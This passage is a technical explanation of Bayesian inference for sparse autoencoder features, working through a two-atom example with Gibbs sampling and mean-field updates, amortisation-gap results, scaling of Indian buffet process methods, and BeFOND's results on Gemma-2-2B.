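With a single atom, we could use Bayes' rule to compute the feature's inclusion probability from the activation vector's component along that atom. When atoms overlap, the probability that one feature is active also depends on which others are active, so we have to consider combinations of features. Suppose for now that we know the dictionary, the noise level and the feature frequencies, and want to infer only which features are active in one input.

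### Two overlapping atoms

Take an activation space with two dimensions and two atoms, $\phi_1 = (1, 0)$ and $\phi_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$. Both have length one, and their overlap $\phi_1 \cdot \phi_2$ is 0.8. Each feature is on with prior probability 0.1, independently of the other, and always has strength 1 when it is on. The noise has variance $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ in each dimension, and the observed activation vector is $x = (0.9, 0.3)$. The posterior probability of a combination $z = (z_1, z_2)$ is then

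$$P(z \mid x) \propto P(z)\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - z_1\phi_1 - z_2\phi_2\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

There are only four combinations, so we can enumerate them:

| Features on | Reconstruction | Squared error | Prior | Prior × exponential | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.00900 | 7.6% |
| Feature 1 only | (1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.05459 | 46.1% |
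| Feature 2 only | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.05459 | 46.1% |
| Both | (1.8, 0.6) | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.00011 | 0.1% |

Adding the probabilities of the rows in which a feature is on gives its inclusion probability, 46.2% for each feature. If an SAE used the atoms as encoder weights, both features would score 0.9. A shared threshold would then switch on both or neither, which are the two least probable combinations.

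The two inclusion probabilities are correct, but they don't show how the features depend on each other. Multiplying them as if the features were independent would give a 21% probability that both are on, which is more than 200 times too high, and a 71% probability that at least one is on, when the correct figure is 92%. A monitor that raises an alarm when two features occur together therefore needs their joint probability, which can't be calculated from the separate inclusion probabilities alone.

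The very low probability of "both" also depends on fixing the strengths at 1. The two features reproduce $x$ exactly when each has strength 0.5. If the strengths instead have a Gaussian slab of variance 1, the probability of "both" rises to 3%, "neither" rises to 26%, and each feature alone falls to 35%.

Enumerating every combination of active features is impossible at realistic dictionary sizes. A dictionary of 16,384 atoms has about $10^{4932}$ combinations, and about $10^{146}$ of them have exactly 50 active features. Practical methods therefore have to approximate the posterior, usually by updating one feature at a time.

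### Explaining away

Those updates start from the odds of one feature when the state of the other is known. In the example, the log-odds of feature 1 are

$$\log\frac{P(z_1 = 1 \mid z_2, x)}{P(z_1 = 0 \mid z_2, x)} = \log\frac{0.1}{0.9} + \frac{\phi_1 \cdot x - \tfrac12 - z_2\, \phi_1 \cdot \phi_2}{\sigma^2} = 1.80 - 8 z_2$$

If feature 2 is off, feature 1 has an 86% probability of being on. If feature 2 is on, this drops to 0.2%, because feature 2 already accounts for most of the activation vector. This effect, where one cause becomes less likely because another accounts for the same evidence, is called explaining away. The 46% in the table is the average of the two cases, weighted by their probabilities.

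*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, by Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, illustrates this with the textbook example of rain and a sprinkler. Rain wets both the lawn and the roof, the sprinkler wets only the lawn, and each has a prior probability of 10%. When the lawn is wet and the roof reading is halfway between wet and dry, each cause has a probability of 29%. If the roof reading changes to wet, the probability of rain rises to 96% and that of the sprinkler falls to 3%. The sprinkler becomes less likely even though the lawn reading, the only one it affects, has not changed.

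### Gibbs sampling

Gibbs sampling draws combinations from the posterior by resampling one feature at a time from these conditional probabilities. If both features start off, feature 1 switches on with probability 86%. Feature 2 then switches on with probability 0.2% if feature 1 is on and 86% if it is off. One pass through all the features is a sweep. The fraction of sweeps in which a feature is on estimates its inclusion probability, and the fraction in which both are on estimates their joint probability.

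The early sweeps depend on the starting point. The chance that feature 2 is on is 12% after one sweep, 36% after five and 46% after twenty, so users usually discard the early sweeps. Successive sweeps are also correlated, and once feature 2 is on, it stays on for about seven sweeps on average. Estimating the chance that it is on with a standard error of one percentage point therefore takes about 16,000 sweeps, whereas about 2,500 independent draws would be enough.

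With less noise, the sampler can get stuck. If the noise variance is 0.02, the exact posterior gives a probability of almost exactly 50% to each feature being active alone. To switch from one to the other, the sampler must pass through "neither" or "both", which are now so improbable that it switches only about once in 53 million sweeps. A run of a few thousand sweeps would give a probability of 100% to whichever feature it found first. One remedy is to add a move that turns one feature off and the other on in a single step.

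If the strengths are unknown, the sampler draws them too. Let $s$ be the component along atom $i$ of whatever the other active features leave unexplained. With a slab of variance $\tau^2$, the log-odds of feature $i$ become

$$\log\frac{\pi_i}{1-\pi_i} + \frac12 \log\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2} + \frac{\tau^2 s^2}{2\sigma^2(\sigma^2+\tau^2)}$$

and if the feature comes on, its strength has a normal distribution with mean $\tau^2 s/(\sigma^2+\tau^2)$ and variance $\sigma^2\tau^2/(\sigma^2+\tau^2)$. For $s = 0.9$, $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ and $\tau^2 = 1$, that is a strength of 0.82 with a standard deviation of 0.30. The samples thus also express the uncertainty about strength.

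For 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, one sweep of the sampler takes roughly 38 million multiplications, about as many as one pass through an SAE's encoder. But the sampler needs many sweeps per token, and the steps within each sweep must run one after another.

### Mean-field updates

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The mean-field version treats the features as independent given the input and gives feature $i$ a probability $r_i$. It then adjusts these probabilities to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the approximation $q$ to the exact posterior $p$:

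$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_z q(z) \log\frac{q(z)}{p(z \mid x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and it becomes large when $q$ gives substantial probability to a combination that is almost impossible under $p$. The best value of each $r_i$, with the other held fixed, follows from the earlier log-odds with the other feature's on/off state replaced by its probability:

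$$\log\frac{r_1}{1-r_1} = 1.80 - 8 r_2, \qquad \log\frac{r_2}{1-r_2} = 1.80 - 8 r_1$$

Both features start at the prior value of 10%, and feature 1 is updated first. It rises to 73%, which pushes feature 2 down to 1.7%. This lets feature 1 rise to 84%, which pushes feature 2 down to 0.7%, and the updates settle at 85.2% and 0.7%. If feature 2 is updated first, the two final values are swapped. The data favour neither feature, so the order of the updates alone determines the result.

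| Method | Feature 1 only | Feature 2 only | Neither | Both | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior, or a long Gibbs run | 46.1% | 46.1% | 7.6% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Mean-field, feature 1 first | 84.6% | 0.1% | 14.7% | 0.6% | 0.61 |
| Mean-field, feature 2 first | 0.1% | 84.6% | 14.7% | 0.6% | 0.61 |
| Exact inclusion probabilities, multiplied | 24.9% | 24.9% | 28.9% | 21.4% | 1.24 |

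More iterations would not help, because the updates have already converged. They converge to a lopsided answer because the KL divergence heavily penalises putting probability on "both". The independent distribution in the last row has the correct inclusion probabilities, but it puts 21% on "both", and the lopsided answer scores twice as well. The method therefore avoids an almost impossible combination by giving inaccurate inclusion probabilities, and it is confident about which feature is on even though the data provide no evidence about it.

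Updating both features at once does not solve the problem either. With full steps, both probabilities alternate between 85% and 0.7% forever. Very small steps from equal starting values bring both to 32%, but a slight difference between the two would lead to one of the lopsided answers instead. A better remedy is to run the updates from several starting points and average the resulting distributions. Averaging the two mean-field rows gives 42% to each feature alone, 15% to neither and 0.6% to both, which is much closer to the truth. However, each additional ambiguous pair doubles the number of solutions to find.

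Vafaii and colleagues show that mean-field inference is guaranteed to have a single solution if the smallest eigenvalue of a certain matrix exceeds −4. The matrix has zeros on its diagonal, and its other entries are the overlaps between different atoms divided by the noise variance. In the two-atom example the smallest eigenvalue is −8, and it would exceed −4 only if the noise variance were above 0.2. For atoms of equal length, the condition holds if the length is less than two standard deviations of the noise. The rain and sprinkler example meets the condition, with an eigenvalue of −3.6, and mean-field inference works well there. It gives each cause 23% for the halfway roof reading (the exact figure is 29%), and 97% and 2% for the wet roof (the exact figures are 96% and 3%). Overlap alone therefore does not make mean-field inference fail, but strong overlap combined with low noise can,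 and neither is unusual for a feature that an SAE has split into near-duplicates.

### Why one projection cannot give the exact probability

Most SAE encoders do not iterate, and they compute each feature from a single weighted sum of the activation vector's entries, called a projection. Vafaii and colleagues proved that this design cannot produce exact inclusion probabilities. Their Proposition 4.1 assumes the same model as the example, with independent on/off features and Gaussian noise. If atom $i$ is neither perpendicular nor parallel to some other atom, then no weights $w_i$, bias $b_i$ and function $f_i$ satisfy

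$$f_i(w_i \cdot x + b_i) = P(z_i = 1 \mid x) \quad \text{for every } x$$

The example shows the idea of the proof. Write $a_2(x)$ for the log-odds of feature 2 when feature 1 is off, and $S$ for the logistic function, which converts log-odds into a probability. Summing over the two states of feature 2 gives the log-odds $L(x)$ of feature 1, and their gradient, which is the direction in which they rise fastest, is

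$$\nabla L(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\left[\phi_1 - g(x)\,\phi_2\right], \qquad g(x) = S(a_2) - S(a_2 - 8)$$

When feature 2 is clearly absent, or clearly present even after allowing for feature 1, $g$ is near 0 and the gradient points along $\phi_1 = (1, 0)$. In between, when either feature could explain the input, $g$ is near 1 and the gradient points along $\phi_1 - \phi_2 = (0.2, -0.6)$. The direction of the relevant evidence therefore changes with the input, whereas the gradient of a function of one projection is always parallel to its weight vector $w_i$. The proof for larger dictionaries uses inputs far from the origin, where nearly all the other features are certain to be on or off, and shows that the gradient changes direction in the same way.

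Neither direction works as a fixed encoder. An encoder that uses only the input's component along $\phi_1$ gives the same output for $(0.9, -0.3)$, $(0.9, 0.3)$ and $(0.9, 0.6)$, but the exact probabilities that feature 1 is active are 84%, 46% and 14%. An encoder that uses the component along $\phi_1 - \phi_2$ separates these inputs but, without noise, gives exactly zero both when neither feature is active and when both are. An intermediate direction reduces the error on average but cannot remove it.

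The proposition covers ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, including Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for its Gemma models. It also covers BatchTopK once a fixed threshold has replaced the batch competition, its nested "Matryoshka" variant, and gated SAEs that use the same weights to decide whether a feature is on and to measure its strength. It doesn't cover TopK, because whether a TopK feature comes on depends on the scores of all the others. This competition is a crude form of explaining away, but TopK can still be wrong. In the two-atom example, with the atoms as encoder weights, the two scores tie, so TopK with $k = 1$ would pick a feature arbitrarily. With $k = 2$ it would report both, a combination that has a probability of 0.1%.

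An impossibility proof does not establish how large the error is. In the rain and sprinkler case, Vafaii and colleagues numerically fitted the best possible single-projection encoder and found an average KL divergence of 0.022, compared with 0.009 for mean-field. Both are small, but the encoder's errors are visible at particular inputs. With the halfway roof reading, it gave rain a probability of 22% and the sprinkler 14%, although the two are equally likely. They also prove that mean-field inference run to convergence beats every such encoder on average, provided some pair of atoms overlaps without being parallel and the eigenvalue condition holds. That condition fails in the two-atom example, so the theorem does not guarantee the result there.

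### The amortisation gap

The amortisation gap is how far the best one-step encoder falls short of optimising the feature activations separately for each input. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that under superposition the gap exists even without noise. The proof assumes that at most $K$ of $N$ features are active, with $K$ at least 2, and that the activation vector has fewer than $N$ dimensions but enough for an iterative method to recover every combination of active features.

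Their proof looks at inputs with a single active feature. A ReLU encoder must give the active feature its correct score and every other feature a score of zero or below. When two of these inputs are added, each active feature's score becomes its correct value plus its score on the other input. That extra score must be zero for the sum to be right. Repeating this for every pair gives an $N \times N$ table of scores that is zero everywhere except on the diagonal, so it has rank $N$. But the scores come from a vector with only $M$ entries, so the rank cannot exceed $M$, which is a contradiction.

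The theorem is a worst-case result showing that a one-pass encoder gets some combinations wrong. Such an encoder can still get most of the common ones right, and the argument does not cover encoders with several layers. Unlike Proposition 4.1, the theorem requires superposition, so it does not apply to the two-atom example, which has as many dimensions as atoms. In that example, the noise still prevents a single projection from giving exact probabilities.

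O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 active features per input. They scored each method by the mean correlation coefficient, which pairs each true feature with a learned one and averages the correlations between their values, so 1 is perfect. When they trained encoders on the true activations, an encoder with a hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE's one-layer encoder. When they supplied the true dictionary, per-input optimisation starting from the SAE's output scored highest. But when the dictionary had to be learned too, per-input optimisation on the SAE's dictionary scored about the same as the SAE. Only sparse coding, which also optimises each input's activations during training, scored more than 10% higher.

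The evidence from a language model is mixed. The same authors trained three dictionaries of 16,896 atoms on GPT-2, had GPT-4o describe 500 features from each, and tested how well a second copy of GPT-4o could use the descriptions to predict where the features were active. On a score that balances misses against false alarms, the median was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for both the SAE and an iterative method. The authors suspect they trained the iterative method poorly. The test also measures how easy a feature is to describe, and a feature can be easy to describe even if the encoder often misses it.

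*The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders* (Sun and colleagues, 2026) connects the shared encoder to several known defects of SAEs. In splitting, one feature breaks into several narrower ones. In absorption, a specific feature takes over some of the cases that belong to a general one. Some atoms also never activate, while others activate almost everywhere. Sun and colleagues found that these defects trade off against each other during training, and that optimising partly or wholly per input reduced them. Their proposed compromise, LocA-SAE, groups closely related features by the angles between them to avoid the full computation of per-input optimisation.

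### When better inference does not help

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found that keeping an SAE's dictionary but replacing its encoder with a better inference method helped little on synthetic data. They trained SAEs on some combinations of features and tested them on others. They then froze each SAE's dictionary and ran FISTA, an iterative algorithm that minimises the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty separately for each input.

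With the true dictionary, FISTA recovered the features with a mean correlation of at least 0.95 on familiar combinations and 0.83 on new ones, at every size up to 10,000. With the SAEs' dictionaries, the encoder and FISTA both scored between about 0.15 and 0.4, whether FISTA started from zero or from the encoder's output. Classical dictionary learning, which alternates between running FISTA and updating the atoms, scored 0.75 to 0.95 on the smaller problems. The SAEs' atoms had the right lengths but pointed in the wrong directions. With 5,000 features and 10 active per input, a ReLU SAE activated about 120, and fewer than 1% of these were correct. A TopK SAE activated the right number, but only 3% were correct.

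The two-atom example shows why inference cannot repair such a dictionary. Suppose an SAE has blended the two features into a single atom along $(0.9, 0.3)$. Exact Bayesian inference with the same noise, strength and prior gives that atom an inclusion probability of 91%, even though the network has no such feature.

This result has exceptions. FISTA with a tuned penalty raised recovery from 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs with 5,000 features, still far below the 0.95 that the true dictionary allows. TopK did much better on small problems. With 100 features, the average cosine between its atoms and the true ones was 0.93, and FISTA on its dictionary scored about 0.87 on new combinations. In a separate run of the same size, TopK's own encoder levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45, even on familiar combinations. The encoder was probably the weak part here, so better inference helps once the atoms are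 nearly right.

FISTA also finds only the peak of the posterior under a Laplace prior, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues did not test inclusion probabilities. The difference can matter in the two-atom example with a penalty of 0.1, where FISTA would turn both features on at strength 0.44. That result is reasonable if strengths vary freely between 0 and 1, as they did in the paper's data, but if strengths are fixed at 1, having both features on is the least likely of the four combinations.

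Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the paper compared how well simple classifiers could label texts using each method's output. On Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 atoms, average accuracy over eight datasets was 95.8% for classical dictionary learning, 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for the raw activations. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, the figures were 92.4%, 92.2% and 92.2%. These differences are small, and they do not show how much better inference alone would contribute, because classical dictionary learning also learned its own dictionary.

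Inference may matter more during training, when it influences which atoms the SAE learns. Vafaii and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with BeFOND, an SAE without an encoder that learns its dictionary using updates like the mean-field ones above. Using 4,096 atoms in 256 dimensions, they removed the terms through which overlapping features suppress each other, an effect called explaining away. The mean correlation between the learned and true atoms was 0.28 without these terms, and rose to 0.69 when they restored only the suppressive terms.

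## Fitting the dictionary to millions or billions of activations

The examples so far assumed a known dictionary. In practice, a Bayesian model must learn its atoms, frequencies and noise level from the same activation vectors whose features it infers. Researchers often fit SAE dictionaries to billions of such vectors. In 2013, the largest dataset for an Indian buffet process model had about 100,000 observations, with 50 features. BeFOND, the encoder-free model described above, has since learned 524,288 features from 50 million activation vectors, but it drops much of the Bayesian model to do so.

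### What limits scale

A Gibbs sampler alternates between two steps. It resamples the switches of every token with the dictionary held fixed, and then resamples the atoms, frequencies and noise level with the switches held fixed. The switches take most of the arithmetic. For each feature at each token, the sampler multiplies the entries of the atom by the corresponding entries of whatever the other active features leave unexplained. With a billion tokens, 100,000 features and 2,304 dimensions, one sweep takes

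$$10^9 \times 10^5 \times 2{,}304 \approx 2.3 \times 10^{17}$$

multiplications, each followed by an addition. As with a single token, this is about as much work as one pass through an SAE's encoder. A processor that sustained $10^{14}$ multiply-adds a second would finish in about 40 minutes.

This figure is for a sampler that stores the unexplained part of each activation vector and updates it whenever a switch changes. Recomputing the reconstruction for every switch could make the sweep take up to 100,000 times more computation.

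Gibbs sampling's sequential steps are a bigger obstacle than its total amount of computation. An SAE scores all 100,000 features in one matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do very efficiently. A Gibbs sweep has to update the features one after another, even if it processes different tokens in parallel. Because the sampler needs many sweeps, it must also either store the activation vectors, which take 4.6 terabytes at two bytes an entry, or run the language model again for each sweep. SAE training can use each vector once and discard it.

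Finding new features is harder still. An uncollapsed sampler, which stores an explicit value for every atom, proposes a new feature by drawing its direction from the prior. Zhang, Dubey and Williamson (2017) point out in *Parallel Markov Chain Monte Carlo for the Indian Buffet Process* that the chance of drawing a good direction falls as the number of dimensions grows. A random direction has a cosine above 0.5 with a given target about once in 1,200 draws in 36 dimensions, but less than once in $10^{145}$ draws in 2,304 dimensions.

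A collapsed sampler avoids the guess by averaging over all possible atoms. But this makes each token's switches depend on those of every other token, so the sampler can no longer update tokens in parallel.

Exact dictionary updates also need a lot of memory. Atoms that are active together contribute to the same activation vectors, so the best value of one atom depends on how often it occurs with each of the others. For 524,288 atoms, the table of these pairwise counts takes up 1.1 terabytes at four bytes an entry. Inverting it takes on the order of $10^{17}$ multiplications, about as many as the Gibbs sweep above.

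### Classical methods for larger datasets

Zhang and colleagues combined the two kinds of sampler. Each processor holds a share of the tokens and resamples the switches of existing features, using stored atoms. One processor, picked at random, also proposes new features with their atoms averaged out. After a few rounds, a master processor collects the counts, draws new atoms and frequencies, and sends them to the others. The samples converge to the exact posterior, unlike those from an earlier parallel method that relied on approximations. On a small test set of 1,000 artificial images of 36 pixels each, moving from one processor to five gave a significant speed-up with little difference in quality.

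More processors would not speed up the discovery of features, however. In each round, one processor proposes new features, drawing a Poisson number with mean $\alpha/N$ for each of its tokens. With $P$ processors, it holds $N/P$ tokens, so it proposes $\alpha/P$ new features per round on average. Each round also takes about $1/P$ as long, so the number of features proposed per unit of time stays about the same. With $\alpha = 50$ and a single processor, reaching 100,000 features would take about 2,000 sweeps even if the sampler accepted every proposal.

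*Scaling the Indian Buffet Process via Submodular Maximization* (Reed and Ghahramani, 2013) compared several methods on an IBP model with switches but no strengths. The table gives the worst-case amount of computation per iteration for four of them, and what that amount would be for a billion tokens, 100,000 features and 2,304 dimensions.

| Method | Cost of one iteration | Operations at language-model scale |
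|---|---|---|
| Uncollapsed Gibbs | $NK^2D$ | $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Accelerated Gibbs, which averages over the atoms | $N(K^2 + KD)$ | $1.0 \times 10^{19}$ |
| Variational IBP, which uses mean-field updates | $NK^2D$ | $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Submodular maximisation | $N(K^2D + K^3 \ln K)$ | $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ |

These are upper bounds, and efficient code can run well below them. The uncollapsed sampler, for example, needs only the $2.3 \times 10^{17}$ operations calculated above if it stores the unexplained part of each vector. Reed and Ghahramani found that the last term of the submodular method's complexity grew more slowly than $K^2$ in practice.

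The submodular method picks a single best on/off pattern for each input and keeps a probability distribution only over the atoms. It therefore gives no inclusion probabilities, which were the main reason for wanting a Bayesian model here, but it can use a fast greedy search that adds and removes one feature at a time. If no atom has negative entries, switching on one feature never increases the benefit of switching on another. This property, called submodularity, guarantees that the search achieves at least about a third of the best possible improvement. In tests with up to 12 features, it achieved at least 95% of the best improvement more than 99.9% of the time. The guarantee does not apply to language models, whose atoms have negative entries and can have positive or negative inner products with each other.

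Their largest test had 100,000 artificial observations, 1,000 dimensions and 50 features. By the count used above, a sweep at language-model scale takes about 46 million times as many operations as a sweep over these data. The uncollapsed sampler still failed to reach a good solution, and the variational methods had trouble escaping poor local optima. A simpler matrix factorisation without an IBP prior matched or beat every method except the submodular one. All the methods started with the true number of features, so the test did not show whether any of them could find it.

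The results on real data were closer. On the tags of 25,000 photographs, the submodular method converged more than ten times faster than accelerated Gibbs, but accelerated Gibbs eventually found a better solution.

Stochastic variational inference updates the dictionary after each small batch of inputs, as SAE training does. Shah, Knowles and Ghahramani (2015), in *An Empirical Study of Stochastic Variational Algorithms for the Beta Bernoulli Process*, applied it to truncated beta process factor analysis. Each step infers the switches and strengths for a batch $B$. It then works out what the posterior for the atoms and frequencies would be if the whole dataset resembled that batch, and moves part of the way there:

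$$\lambda_t = (1-\rho_t)\,\lambda_{t-1} + \rho_t\left(\eta + \frac{N}{|B|}\sum_{n \in B}\hat\eta_n\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ holds the parameters of that posterior, $\eta$ is the prior's contribution, $\hat\eta_n$ is the contribution of input $n$, and $\rho_t$ is a step size that shrinks over time. For a feature's frequency, each input contributes the probability that the feature is on for that input, so the sum estimates the number of inputs for which the feature is on.

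The amount of computation per step depends on the batch size, not on $N$, but how good the result is depends on how the method infers the switches. On synthetic, image and genomic data, Shah and colleagues found that the most important thing was to keep the dependence among the switches and strengths of the same input, for example by running a Gibbs sampler within each step. Mean-field inference needs the least computation but harms the result most, because it drops this dependence. This also caused its lopsided answers in the two-atom example.

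Rare features remain difficult to learn. Suppose a feature is active on one token in a million, or 1,000 tokens in a billion. With batches of 4,096 tokens, it appears in about one batch in 244. The estimated count for the full dataset is about 244,000 from a batch that contains the feature and close to zero from any other. These estimates are correct on average, but with a step size of 0.01, the weight of one occurrence falls to about 9% of its initial value before the next. The atom's direction then depends mainly on the last one or two occurrences. As the step size shrinks, the direction eventually averages over more occurrences, but learning also slows.

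A neural encoder could replace the inference within each step by predicting the switch probabilities in one pass. That would bring the compute close to an SAE's but reintroduce the amortisation gap. By Proposition 4.1, an encoder with a single projection per feature also could not compute the exact probabilities.

### BeFOND's objective and inference

These three papers tested their methods on images, recordings, photo tags and genomic data. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* tested BeFOND on activation vectors from Gemma-2-2B. BeFOND uses the same kind of model as the two-atom example, with $K$ on/off features and Gaussian noise. Feature $i$ has a prior probability $\pi_i$, and a mean-field approximation gives it a probability $r_i$ of being on. (BeFOND allows a different noise variance in each dimension, but the formulas here use a single $\sigma^2$.)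 Inference and learning both minimise the variational free energy:

$$F = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\Big\lVert x - \sum_i r_i\phi_i\Big\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i \lVert\phi_i\rVert^2\, r_i(1-r_i) + \frac{D}{2}\log\sigma^2 + \beta\sum_i\left[r_i\log\frac{r_i}{\pi_i} + (1-r_i)\log\frac{1-r_i}{1-\pi_i}\right]$$

The first term is the error of the average reconstruction. The second penalises uncertainty about whether each feature is on. For example, if $x$ is half of an atom and $r_i = 0.5$, the average reconstruction is perfect, but the feature must be either on or off, and both reconstructions miss by half an atom. The third term stops the model from explaining everything as noise. The last penalises probabilities that move away from the prior, with a weight $\beta$ that is 1 in ordinary Bayesian inference.

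With $\beta = 1$, the free energy $F$ equals the KL divergence from the approximation to the exact posterior, minus the log-probability of the activation vector under the model. Lowering $F$ with the dictionary fixed therefore improves the approximation. Changing the dictionary to lower $F$ while the probabilities $r_i$ stay fixed raises a lower bound on the log-probability of the data.

For inference, let $u_i$ be the log-odds of $r_i$ and $u_i^0$ the log-odds of its prior. BeFOND changes the log-odds at the rate

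$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\left[\phi_i\cdot\Big(x - \sum_{j\neq i} r_j\phi_j\Big) - \tfrac12\lVert\phi_i\rVert^2\right] - \beta\,(u_i - u_i^0)$$

The bracketed term is the evidence for feature $i$ after subtracting what the other features probably contribute. This subtraction implements explaining away. The last term pulls the log-odds towards the prior. With $\beta = 1$, setting the rate to zero gives the mean-field equations from the two-atom example, so with a fixed prior BeFOND can converge to the same lopsided solutions.

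Ordinary gradient descent on the log-odds would multiply this rate by $r_i(1-r_i)$, which would make updates about 1,000 times slower for a feature with a probability of 0.1%. BeFOND cancels this factor by using the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probability distribution.

BeFOND also updates all the features at once, so it avoids the long chain of steps in a Gibbs sweep. It doesn't need a table of overlaps between atoms, because it adds up the expected reconstruction $\sum_j r_j\phi_j$ and then compares the result with every atom. At 524,288 features, this takes about 2.4 billion multiplications per token, compared with 275 billion for the full table.

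### Counting the same evidence repeatedly

The Gemma results come from a version of BeFOND in which the prior changes during inference. After each step, the current probabilities become the new prior, and the model applies the same activation vector again. If every step were exact, the distribution after $t$ steps would be

$$q_t(z) \propto p(z)\; p(x \mid z)^{t/\beta}$$

so the evidence from a single activation vector would count $t/\beta$ times. This "rolling" prior makes sense for a sequence of observations of the same scene, because each step then brings new data. Vafaii and colleagues acknowledge that replaying one stored observation is not ordinary conditioning.

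The Gemma tests used ten steps, with $\beta = 1.5$ for the widest dictionary, so BeFOND counts the evidence about 6.7 times. For an isolated feature with a prior of 1% to reach a probability of 50%, Bayes' rule requires evidence of 99 to 1 in favour of its presence, whereas ten steps of BeFOND require only 2 to 1.

The value of $r_i$ after several steps is not the posterior probability that feature $i$ is active, even if the model is correct. In the two-atom example, suppose the activation vector is $(0.92, 0.3)$ instead of $(0.9, 0.3)$, which favours feature 1 very slightly. The exact inclusion probabilities for features 1 and 2 are then 47.8% and 45.9% respectively, but ten steps of BeFOND with the settings for the widest dictionary give 99.999% and 0.002%. A trained model learns its own atoms and noise level, so its numbers would differ from these.

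### Learning rare features faster

After inferring the probabilities for a batch, BeFOND updates the dictionary $\Phi$, whose columns are the atoms, at the rate

$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt} = \eta\,\big(\langle x\,r^\top\rangle - \Phi E\big)\,E_p^{-1}$$

where $\eta$ is now the learning rate and the angle brackets denote an average over the batch. $E$ is a table of how often each pair of features is on together, according to the inferred probabilities, with each feature's own frequency on the diagonal. $E_p$ is the same table calculated from the prior. The first term in the bracket measures how the activation vectors go together with the features, and the second is what the current dictionary predicts. When they agree, the dictionary stops changing.

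Under the other rules, the noise variance moves towards the expected squared error, and each $\pi_i$ moves towards the average inferred probability that feature $i$ is active. None of these updates requires backpropagation through the inference steps, which saves memory.

The factor $E_p^{-1}$ speeds up the learning of rare features. For an isolated feature that is on with probability $p$, ordinary gradient descent averages over all inputs, but only a fraction $p$ of them carry information about the atom, so the error in the atom shrinks as $e^{-\eta p t}$. A feature on in one token in 100,000 therefore takes 10,000 times as long to learn as one on in a tenth of tokens. Dividing the gradient by $p$ makes the error shrink as $e^{-\eta t}$ for both. The general version is called Fisher preconditioning, because $E_p$ comes from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a change in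 the dictionary affects the distribution of the data.

Vafaii and colleagues proved that if $E_p$ equals $E$, every error in the dictionary shrinks at the same rate. Suppose instead that a dictionary has 524,288 atoms and each feature's frequency is proportional to $1/i$, where $i$ is its rank. With ordinary gradient descent, the error in the slowest direction takes at least 524,288 times as long to shrink as the error in the fastest. Adam, the usual optimiser for SAEs, reduces this imbalance by adjusting the step size for each parameter. A simplified analysis of Adam, which assumes known switches and a fixed step-size adjustment, still gives a ratio of at least 724.

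The theorem holds the batch and its inferred probabilities fixed, so it covers how fast the dictionary learns from a batch, not how much evidence the batch contains. Each update moves the dictionary towards the best fit for the current batch. If a feature is on at only one token in the batch, the best atom for that batch depends heavily on the noise in one activation vector, and Fisher preconditioning moves the atom there just as quickly. Averaging out the noise still requires small learning rates and many batches. Faster learning seems to outweigh this drawback, at least on synthetic data. BeFOND recovered more of the dictionary after 1,000 updates than versions that learned with an ordinary gradient did after 100,000, although each version was tuned separately.

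$E$ and $E_p$ each have one entry per pair of features, so storing either would again take 1.1 terabytes at the largest width. BeFOND stores only the probabilities for the batch, about 8.6 gigabytes for 4,096 tokens, and calculates the products it needs from them. It applies the inverse using standard linear solvers that do not require the full table.

### Results on Gemma-2-2B

Vafaii and colleagues trained BeFOND and several baselines on 50 million activation vectors from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They first used statistics from 500 million tokens to whiten the vectors, which makes the entries uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. They then ran two tests. Single-feature probing measures how accurately a simple classifier can detect a concept from the output of one feature, averaged over 113 tasks. RAVEL measures whether changing features can alter one attribute of an entity, such as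 the country a city is in, without altering the others. Its score averages success at these two goals.

| Atoms | Test | BeFOND | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | Mean-field with Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | Probing | 0.771 | 0.767 | 0.768 | 0.761 |
| 16,384 | RAVEL | 0.786 | 0.729 | 0.731 | 0.696 |
| 65,536 | Probing | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.772 | 0.757 |
| 65,536 | RAVEL | 0.814 | 0.745 | 0.737 | 0.733 |
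| 131,072 | Probing | 0.785 | 0.773 | 0.773 | 0.754 |
| 131,072 | RAVEL | 0.816 | 0.751 | 0.739 | 0.734 |
| 524,288 | Probing | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.774 | 0.751 |
| 524,288 | RAVEL | 0.827 | 0.748 | 0.743 | 0.685 |

BeFOND's lead over the best baseline on RAVEL grows from 5.5 percentage points at the smallest width to 7.9 at the largest. Its lead in probing is at most 1.5 points. That lead nearly disappears when the classifier can use five features, with BeFOND scoring 0.817 and BatchTopK 0.814 at the largest width.

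The results are similar when BeFOND is compared with the Gemma Scope SAEs, which Google trained on 4 to 8 billion tokens at these widths. With only 16,384 atoms, BeFOND scores higher on RAVEL than the best Gemma Scope SAE of any width, which scores 0.756. In single-feature probing, the best Gemma Scope SAE scores slightly higher at 65,536 atoms (0.779 against 0.776), and BeFOND scores higher at 131,072 and 524,288.

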